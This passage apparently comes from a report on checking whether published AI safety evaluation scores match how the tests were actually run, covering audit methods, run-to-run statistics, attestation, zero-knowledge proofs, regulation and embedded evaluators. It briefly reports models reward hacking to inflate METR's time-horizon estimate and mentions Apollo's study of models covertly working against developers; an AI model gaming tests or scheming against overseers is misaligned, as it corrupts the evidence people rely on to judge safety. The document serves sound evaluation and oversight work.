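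| Checking task files | Instructions, reference solutions, scorers and environment files | Many; most of BenchGuard's reports on BIXBench matched no expert correction | False statements in the paper, and faults that appear only during a run |
| Control tests | A working harness, but no real model | Very few if the expected result is right | Leaked training data, weak elicitation and replies that the tests leave out |
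| Reading logs | Full records of the original run | Some; a model's own failure can look like a harness fault | Anything that the harness didn't record |

A missed divergence is usually worse than a false alarm. A person can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the cited lines, but people may stop looking after a clean result from a tool that misses a fifth or half of the discrepancies. An auditor can therefore reasonably start with a method that over-reports and check its results with a stricter one.

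Logs can also resolve questions that the other methods cannot. For CyberMetric, a record of the original requests would show which of the two decoding rules produced the published scores.

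## Which faults each degree of independent checking would catch

Few outsiders can get the code, the logs and the model together, so how far they can check a published score depends on what the evaluator releases. The five degrees of checking are reading the code against the report, re-scoring stored outputs, re-running the original harness, re-implementing the test from the report alone, and obtaining proof that a given program ran on a given model. A check that takes more resources doesn't necessarily catch more faults.

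### What each check needs and what it misses

Reading the code requires the report and the released code, but not a model to run. It can catch contradictions between the two and settings that the report leaves out. It misses flaws in the procedure itself when the code matches the report, and anything outside the released files, such as leaked training data or a network setting on a contractor's server. It also can't establish that the published score came from the released code.

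Re-scoring requires the stored outputs and the correct answers. It takes little compute unless the scorer is a language model, and it still works after the company has retired the tested model. If an auditor uses the original scorer, the check confirms only that the published number follows from the outputs. An auditor who writes a new scorer from the report can also catch errors in extraction, marking and aggregation. But re-scoring takes the outputs as given, so it can't reveal whether the prompt was missing its question.

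Re-running an evaluation requires money, the original harness, the test items and access to the model. It can expose an invented or mistyped score, a lucky run, or a released script that differs from the one behind the published result. It can't expose a fault in the script, because the new run repeats it. Re-running becomes impossible once the company withdraws the model, unless someone has kept the weights.

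Re-implementation requires the report, the test items and the model, but not the original code. It can catch any departure from the report that changes the score by more than chance would, and it exposes details the report leaves out. It misses test answers that leaked into the model's training. It also misses flaws in the procedure the report describes, because the new code follows the same bad rule.

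Proof of execution requires the developer's cooperation but does not reveal the model's weights to the outsider. It can rule out invented scores, substituted models and undisclosed changes to the program, but it cannot catch any fault in the program itself.

Hazardous test content limits most of these checks. If a test includes detailed questions about making a pathogen, the evaluator can't publish them for anyone to re-run. Vetted auditors can work with such material under controlled access. Abbas and colleagues propose a central, trusted protocol for private test sets, which would also help keep the questions out of training data.

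### Eight documented cases

The table applies the five checks to cases from earlier sections. The entries are judgements based on how each fault works, since nobody has tried all five checks on these cases. They assume the auditor writes a new scorer for re-scoring and doesn't read the logs. "Perhaps" means the check would reveal the fault only under certain conditions.

| Case | Read code | Re-score | Re-run | Re-implement | Proof of execution |
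|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's accidental slope penalty | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| CTI-Bench's unstated rule of dropping unreadable answers | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| SafetyRepro's prompts with the question cut off | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| CyberMetric's conflicting decoding settings | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| The wrong Gemini model in Gringras's scaffold study | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
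| Internet access in Anthropic's hacking tests | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Anthropic's bias score of zero, if the models declined to answer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reworded AIME questions in Claude Opus 4.5's training data | No | No | No | No | No |

Reading the code catches four of the eight faults outright, and re-running catches none. This comparison somewhat favours reading, because faults that are easy to see in code are more likely to be documented. None of the checks catches the last two faults, which Anthropic's own staff noticed.

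Several of the uncertain entries depend on how much the fault changes the result. Re-implementing METR's whole test would produce new model runs, and the variation between runs could easily hide an error of 25% or less in the time horizon. Refitting METR's stored results would reveal the error without any new runs. For CyberMetric, an auditor could run the released script and a new version based on the paper. If the two scores differ clearly, the one that matches the published score probably uses the settings that produced it. But the decoding rule barely changed most models' scores in the cybersecurity audit, so for those models the comparison wouldn't show which settings were used.

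The entry for the open internet connection is uncertain for a different reason: someone reading the code would have needed both companies' files.

### Why the same code repeats its error

Suppose a test has 300 questions, and a model answers 210 correctly and 60 wrongly and gives 30 unreadable answers. The report defines accuracy as correct answers divided by all questions, which gives 70%, but the code drops the unreadable answers and calculates 210 / 270, or 77.8%, which is the published figure. If ten outside teams run this code, they will all get about 78%, and readers may become more confident in a wrong number.

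A team that writes its own code from the report gets about 70%. The gap shows that something is wrong, but not which side is at fault. The teams can narrow this down by exchanging outputs and running both scorers on both sets:

| | Original outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original scorer | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| New scorer | 70.0% | 69.7% |

Here, the score depends on the scorer and barely on the outputs, so the teams can ignore the prompts and decoding. They still need to compare both scorers with the report to decide which one is wrong.

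Shared software makes this problem worse. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a widely used library could spread through the research that relies on it. They also propose a shared database of trusted evaluation logs, so that organisations don't all pay for the same runs. The database would make re-scoring much easier, but ten papers that took the same score from it would provide only one piece of evidence for that score.

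### How much two correct runs can differ

Two sound versions of a test rarely produce exactly the same score, so an outsider needs to know how large a gap chance can explain. Suppose that two teams each draw a separate random sample of 300 items, and the model gets about 70% right. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 300) = 2.65 percentage points

For the difference between two independent scores, Abbas and colleagues give the standard formula:

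SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.65² + 2.65²) = 3.74 points

About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, which is 7.3 points here.

The margin is much smaller if both teams use the same items, because an item that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. Each item then counts as +1 if its result goes from wrong to right, −1 if it goes from right to wrong and 0 if it stays the same. If 10% of the items change, equally in both directions, the standard deviation of these values is √0.10, or 0.316. With 300 items, the standard error of the difference is 0.316 / √300, or 1.83 points, and the 95% margin is 3.6 points.

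At a score of 70%, the 5% tolerance that Inspect Evals uses means either 5 points or 3.5 points, depending on how a contributor reads it. The table shows how often a correct re-implementation would exceed each limit by chance:

| | Separate samples of 300 items | The same 300 items, with 10% changing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% margin | 7.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Correct version misses by more than 5 points | 18% | 0.6% |
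| Correct version misses by more than 3.5 points | 35% | 6% |

With separate samples, contributors who use a 5-point tolerance will look for bugs that don't exist almost one time in five. With the same items, that tolerance is too loose, because a fault that lowers the score by 4 points would pass about 71% of the time. The calculated margin of 3.6 points would still miss such a fault about 41% of the time.

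If a contributor runs only 60 of the 300 items to save money, the margin of error for a comparison on the same items grows from 3.6 to 8.0 points. A 5-point difference would then be weak evidence that the results really differ.

Publishing the result for every item lets an outsider calculate the narrower margin and see the direction of the changes. If 30 items change and 15 go each way, chance is a good explanation. If 25 go from right to wrong and 5 go the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven about three times in 10,000.

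If both teams run every item four times and average the results, the margin on the same items falls by half, to 1.8 points. If only the new team repeats its runs, the margin can't fall below about 2.5 points, because the noise in the original run remains. Nobody can reduce that noise once a company has retired the model, so evaluators should do their repeats while they still have access.

Abbas and colleagues suggest repeating each item until the random variation within it, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the variation between items. This works well for estimating one model's score. It can lead to too few repeats when comparing two harnesses on the same items, because the variation between items then cancels out, leaving the noise that more repeats would reduce.

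Greedy decoding doesn't remove all randomness. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. If a computer kept three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first would give 101. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the order can depend on the software and on how many requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token may then change too.

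### Proof from trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or alter it. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the program. It then signs the hash with a secret key to produce an attestation, which anyone who trusts the hardware's maker can use to check which program ran.

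Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety benchmarks when the developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the test:

1. The enclave starts from a public program, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation that links the key to the program.
2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model and sends it to the enclave. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
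3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. It publishes another attestation, which links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

Users can later talk to the model through an enclave that stops if the model's hash doesn't match the hash of the model that was tested. This would prevent a company from testing a cautious model and then deploying a different one.

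The design partly answers the objection about hazardous content, because outsiders can verify the run without seeing the questions. But if the test code is secret too, they can't check it for faults. An auditor could publish the code and keep only the questions secret. Readers could then compare the code with the report, and the attestation would show that this code produced the published score, which they couldn't establish by reading alone.

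Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that ratio matches the $2.61 cost of using a processor without an enclave. At these rates, a test with 300 questions and 1,000 tokens per question would cost about $17 and take 45 hours, compared with 25 minutes on the GPU. For a small model, speed is a bigger obstacle than price. The researchers expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the cost overhead to as little as five times.

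The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it to four bits per weight. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the full model scored 58.9% on the GPU with a different context size. The design can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full one, but not that the two would get the same score. If the company deploys the full model, an attested result from the compressed one is therefore a poor guide to it.

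Attestation doesn't remove random variation in scores. The same compressed model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on three processor setups, and each score could have a valid attestation. The researchers attribute the small differences to random sampling.

The method depends on the signing keys staying secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a paper on a similar design for proprietary software, cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and can then forge attestations. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the enclave.

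A security flaw discovered later can also invalidate the result of an honestly run test. When a hardware maker withdraws trust in a vulnerable version, old attestations from that version fail the check, and someone has to repeat the test on repaired hardware. This is impossible if the developer has deleted the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone check that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs, such as a model's weights, and without trusting a hardware maker. South, Camuto and colleagues applied such proofs to model evaluation in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their software converts the model into a large set of arithmetic constraints and publishes a hash of its weights. For each test item, it then creates a proof that the model with this hash produces the given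 output from the given input. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score.

The developer can also prove how it calculated the score without revealing the individual outputs. South and colleagues point out that someone then has to audit the code for that calculation. The proof would be valid whether the code drops unreadable answers or counts them.

The first proofs were far too slow for large models. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, each proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, and every generated token needs its own proof. A test with 300 one-token answers would have taken almost ten days on one machine.

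In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model. Solberg's system, Sable, appeared the same month.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Time to create a proof | 71–93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the text | 41–50 times as long as running the model |
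| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | 106–477 mebibytes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Covers random sampling of tokens | No | Yes |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives the time figure for FlashProve, and the other figures come from Solberg. The two time ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster.

Cost is no longer a strong objection to proofs for short tests of open models. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for 300 such requests would cost about $19 and take about eight hours on one GPU. An agent test is much harder to prove. The government institutes' joint hacking tests allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, about 150 times the longest text that Solberg tested.

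A Sable proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule and, when the model samples, the random seed, so it would establish the decoding settings that remain uncertain for CyberMetric. But FlashProve normally checks one token per proof, although it can check a whole stored reply against a looser standard. It accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one, so a bad stop sequence could go unnoticed.

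Both systems prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary inference can vary between runs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its Qwen3 versions score within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K. These differences are smaller than the chance variation in a 300-item comparison. It is unknown whether refusals are equally stable, and a different first token could turn a refusal into compliance.

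#### Proving only a sample

South and colleagues suggest that a developer run the model first and later create proofs only for the outputs that someone challenges. Suppose a developer publishes 300 outputs, 10% of them faked, and an auditor then picks 30 at random. The auditor would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one fake, and the proofs would take a tenth of the computation needed to prove all 300. The developer has to publish the outputs before learning which 30 will be checked, because otherwise it could fake only the others.

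Song's FlashProve-Next checks random parts of the calculation instead, which lets the provider run its ordinary model without converting it to whole numbers. By default, it can accept a response even if the provider replaced just under half of its tokens. That is much too lenient for a safety test, where changing a few words can change the score, though it might be acceptable for detecting a company that routes customers to a cheaper model. Reducing the tolerated share to 10% means the proofs need about 6.6 times the computing resources.

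Faster checks are available, but they provide weaker evidence. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports creating a proof in 98.6 milliseconds, compared with 803 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the full calculation. Its detection rate was 96%, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, which checks fingerprints of the model's internal activity.

#### What a valid proof leaves open

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only the model's own calculation for a single inference. In an agent test, the provider could still invent the result of a tool call, and the model would run correctly on false information. If a language model acts as judge, its calculation also needs a proof.

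South and colleagues add that a developer could train a model specifically to pass the benchmark and then give a valid proof of its high score. The leaked AIME questions would have had the same effect without any intent to cheat.

The proof software can also contain the kind of gap it is meant to detect. According to Solberg, the FlashProve team proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but only tested the programs that implement it. A bug could therefore make those programs depart from the proven protocol.

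### Choosing which results to publish

A company can pass every check and still mislead readers by publishing only its best result. Under the assumptions of the 300-item example, the best of 20 identical runs would score about 2.4 points above the average on the same items. Changing the prompt or scorer between runs could make the gap much larger.

Imamura acknowledges that a certificate from an attested audit shows only that one audit produced one result, not that the developer's other audits passed. Imamura proposes that the people relying on the result specify the test configuration in advance. For a model evaluation, that should include the number of runs and how to combine them, because even with a fixed prompt and scorer, a developer could run the evaluation 20 times and keep only the best result.

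A public log of every enclave that starts a test would also let outsiders count the runs with no published result. It wouldn't record private practice runs on ordinary computers. A developer could try many versions of a model there and submit only the one that scored best, unless the auditor keeps the questions secret until the official run.

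## What laws, standards and company commitments require

As of December 2026, the main legal texts in Europe and the United States require large developers to describe their safety evaluations, and the European rules also require them to keep records and bring in outsiders. None of these texts expressly requires a company to show that an evaluation ran as its report describes, although a company can now prove which program produced a safety score, at least for a short test.

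### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can meet this and related duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

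Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers the company's risk analysis, its safeguards and any external evaluations. For each relevant evaluation, the company must describe the tests, the elicitation and the scoring, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs.

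Five samples will probably reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If a fifth of the outputs were empty, five random samples would include at least one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If the harness had cut off the question in 2% of the prompts, the samples would include such a prompt only about 10% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would first have to suspect a fault.

Appendix 3 of the chapter also requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as *Best Practice* (2026) notes. This July guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government institutes. In the Code, reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A faulty harness repeats its fault on every run, so a signatory could meet this requirement with a score that contradicts its own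 report. The Code also lets a company give the AI Office its evaluation code as evidence, along with its description of the method. This would help more, because the regulator could compare the two. The lighter tests that signatories run during development don't have to meet Appendix 3.

Each signatory writes a Framework, a high-level description of how it manages severe risks. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, the signatory must also assess its own adherence to the Framework, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". This would cover a case like Anthropic's weak elicitation in 2024, if the company had committed to better elicitation in its Framework. It probably wouldn't cover a bad stop sequence, because there is no reason for a high-level document to mention one.

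Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect or misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model itself and request access to the source code. Its power to evaluate models is the strongest in any of the texts discussed here, because an official could use it to repeat a company's test. But that power is for investigations rather than routine checks, and the public would see little of the evidence, since EU law protects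 much of what companies send to the AI Office.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also say how much it involved outside evaluators, so a developer that involved none could comply by disclosing that.

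SB 53 does little about unspecified fields, because a summary can easily leave out the decoding rule, the extractor and the denominator policy. It does more about divergences, because it bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about how the company follows its framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would probably protect most evaluators who published a wrong score without knowing about the bug behind it. The ban would also rarely cover a false bias score, because catastrophic risk means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

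SB 53 has no general requirement that companies keep evaluation logs, but a company that redacts its published documents to protect trade secrets or security must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to addressing the problem. The text that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Later amendments removed this clause and replaced most of the text with duties modelled on California's. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

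The lost clause would have addressed unspecified settings, because nobody can replicate a test without knowing them. It would have done less to prevent tests from diverging from their descriptions, because a company could have kept a detailed record of its intended settings without checking that the harness applied them.

### Federal guidance

NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluation, AI 800-2, recommends practices but does not require them. Its influence comes from other documents that build on it. For example, the NAAIMES guidance refers evaluators to it for advice on designing tests and labelling versions of code.

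The four texts impose these duties:

| | Disclose the method | Keep records | Admit outside evaluators | Permit re-execution | Correct false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with two exemptions | The Commission can run its own evaluation | Fines for misleading answers to formal requests |
| California, SB 53 | In summary | Only what the company redacts | No, but it must disclose how far it used them | No | Bans materially false statements, with a good-faith exception |
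| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In summary, much as in California | Much as in California | No | No | Much as in California |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Recommended | Recommended | No duty | No duty | No duty |

A ban on false statements is not quite a duty to correct them. If a company publishes a wrong score in good faith, finds the bug six months later and leaves the old figure online, it isn't obvious that leaving it there counts as making the false statement again.

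### What official evaluators ask of one another

The government institutes' guidance is much more specific than the laws. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators keep full logs of each run, covering the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the environment and the judge model's grading. It also recommends recording the model version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates and the scoring settings. With these records, an auditor could have settled most of the uncertain cases in the cybersecurity audit.

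Two of the recommendations concern selective reporting. Evaluators should label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final one. They should also adjust prompts and settings on one part of the test data and calculate the final score on another part that they haven't looked at. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. But with 300 items, the final score would come from only 60 to 90 of them, which would roughly double its margin of error.

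A companion piece covers what to publish. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's AI safety institute, sets out the minimum that evaluators should share:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to;
- the method;
- the model's version and settings;
- the uncertainty and limitations of the results;
- any conflicts of interest.

Under "method", the guidance includes details that published papers often omit. Evaluators should give the formula or code behind each measure, the prompt and version of any judge model, and the instructions that human graders received. They should also disclose how far people checked the automatic marking. One aim is to let other evaluators replicate the test "where feasible".

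How much evaluators should withhold depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. When evaluators can't release a dataset, they should explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with some made-up examples.

An evaluator who follows both documents will have logs of what happened and will publish a description of what was supposed to happen. Neither document makes comparing the logs with the description a separate step before publication, so an evaluator could follow almost every recommendation and still publish a description that doesn't match what was run.

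### What companies recommend

*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, May 2026) proposes that standards require outside evaluators to report, among other things, the claim being tested, the content of the tasks, the model and its safeguards, the budget of tokens and attempts, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. All of this reporting would be "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

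OpenAI emphasizes elicitation, and its examples justify that. When UK AISI raised the token budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A report that left out the budget would have been hard to interpret. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call a result a lower bound if a larger budget would still raise it.

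The checks for distorted results can matter even more. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get credit without doing the task as intended. Not counting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, a far larger effect than that of the accidental penalty in METR's fitting code.

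OpenAI's proposal is weaker on scoring. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the scoring method in controlled comparisons between models, but its general list for future standards doesn't include the tool that extracts answers from model output, the rule for what counts in the denominator, or the code version. Its recommendations are also addressed to outside evaluators, though the developer's own staff produce most of the scores in a system card.

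Anthropic published recommendations in November 2026 for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, based on its experience with its own tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its specific capabilities, and warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Like OpenAI's proposal, the recommendations are advice, and nobody outside the company can enforce them.

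Companies sometimes correct their reports. Anthropic corrected a claim about ARC-AGI-1 training data in a dated changelog at the front of the system card, giving both the earlier claim and the correct information. Readers could see at once which results to reconsider. A regulator could easily require this format.

### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a finished model also can't see the harness or logs behind the scores a company publishes from its own evaluations.

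In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like" access and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it couldn't make all of its safety information public because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Evaluators would examine that information and publish their evidence and reasoning.

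OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Two of the agreements have fairly detailed public terms. The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the statements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

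| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months, with a team of six |
| Subject | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations work | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Access | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
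| Limits on publication | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Transluce's pilot is the most relevant to divergences because its staff can read both the evaluations and the transcripts they produced, which they would need to check whether a test ran as described. Its stated aim, however, is to assess how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception, which is mainly a question of validity. Transluce may find divergences along the way, but its published terms don't commit it to comparing OpenAI's system cards with the runs behind them.

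OpenAI also lists source code among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can tell whether the evaluator found no fault in the code or never saw it.

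Apollo's terms bar its staff from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the staff can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a published run had used the wrong token limit, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to report the error. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

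### The dispute over independence

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

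Critics also disagree about what makes an evaluator independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, focuses on money and control. Under its conditions, evaluators should have full editorial control, and no AI company should own or govern them. They should have no other significant business with the company they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic similarly rules out evaluators who hold shares in that company.

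By this standard, Transluce's pilot does well on money and less well on control. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves individual staff members and can request redactions. These can hide findings from the public but not from the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete version. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

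*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned about AI risk. Such ties could affect which risks an evaluator studies or how it interprets an ambiguous result. They matter much less for checking whether an evaluation matched its report, because anyone with the same code and report can repeat the check. For example, anyone who sees the log can confirm that it shows a temperature of 0 where the report gives 1.0. Restrictions on publication matter much more, since they can prevent anyone else from seeing the log.

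When to publish findings is also in dispute. OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a working jailbreak, which attackers could use, but there is less reason for it when the finding is a wrong score that readers are already relying on.

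More access for evaluators doesn't by itself show whether an evaluation followed its reported procedure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. Apollo designed this approach for the risk that models secretly work against their developers, but it would also suit a claim such as "we gave the model ten attempts with tools", which an auditor could check in the logs in an afternoon.

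### A minimal rule, and the case against it

None of these texts contains the following rule. It is an inference from the documented cases, and an attempt at the smallest requirement that would reach most of them. For each evaluation that a developer cites in support of a model's release, the developer would have to:

1. keep the full inputs, outputs and marks from the run behind the published score, with the settings, model version and code version;
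2. before publication, have someone who did not run the evaluation compare the report with those records, test the harness with dummy models and check any sandbox for network access;
3. publish the number of missing, unreadable and excluded answers and the number of complete runs beside the score;
4. publish a correction when it finds an error, with the old and new values.

The saved records would have revealed SafetyRepro's cut-off questions and resolved the doubt about CyberMetric's decoding. The review would probably have caught METR's accidental penalty and the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests. The published counts would have exposed CTI-Bench's misleading 100% and Anthropic's bias score of zero. The rule would not have caught the reworded AIME questions, because the evidence of the rewording was in the training data. It would also apply only to developers, and academics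 or non-profits made several of these errors.

The cost would be modest for a large company. Anthropic had already stored the transcripts it searched in 2026, and dummy models and automated checks are cheap. Staff time would cost more because someone has to read the findings, and a review could delay a release. The burden would be greatest for smaller evaluators if regulators extended the rule to them. NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize, and the EU Code allows simpler compliance for small companies.

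Security is a more serious objection, because logs from tests of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons can contain working attacks or dangerous instructions. A large archive of them would attract thieves. The proposed rule would let the company keep the logs in-house, but the public would then have to trust the company's own reviewer, who might be under pressure to approve a report before a launch. Letting vetted outsiders see a sample would reduce that problem but increase the number of people who could leak the material.

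The rule could also falsely reassure readers, who might take "reviewed" to mean that the model is safe when the reviewer had checked only that the report matched the run. A badly designed test would pass if the report described it accurately. Some mismatches between the report and the run would also pass, because even the best tools for comparing papers with code don't catch them all. The published statement would have to specify what the reviewer compared.

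The hardest problem is that the rule would give companies an incentive to write less. If a company has to answer for every mismatch between its report and its code, the easiest way to avoid one is to describe the procedure vaguely, for example by leaving out the temperature. The rule would therefore need to list the settings that every report must include, such as the nine fields that Berriche and colleagues audited. It would also need to protect companies that promptly correct honest mistakes, as California's good-faith exception partly does, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to look for them.
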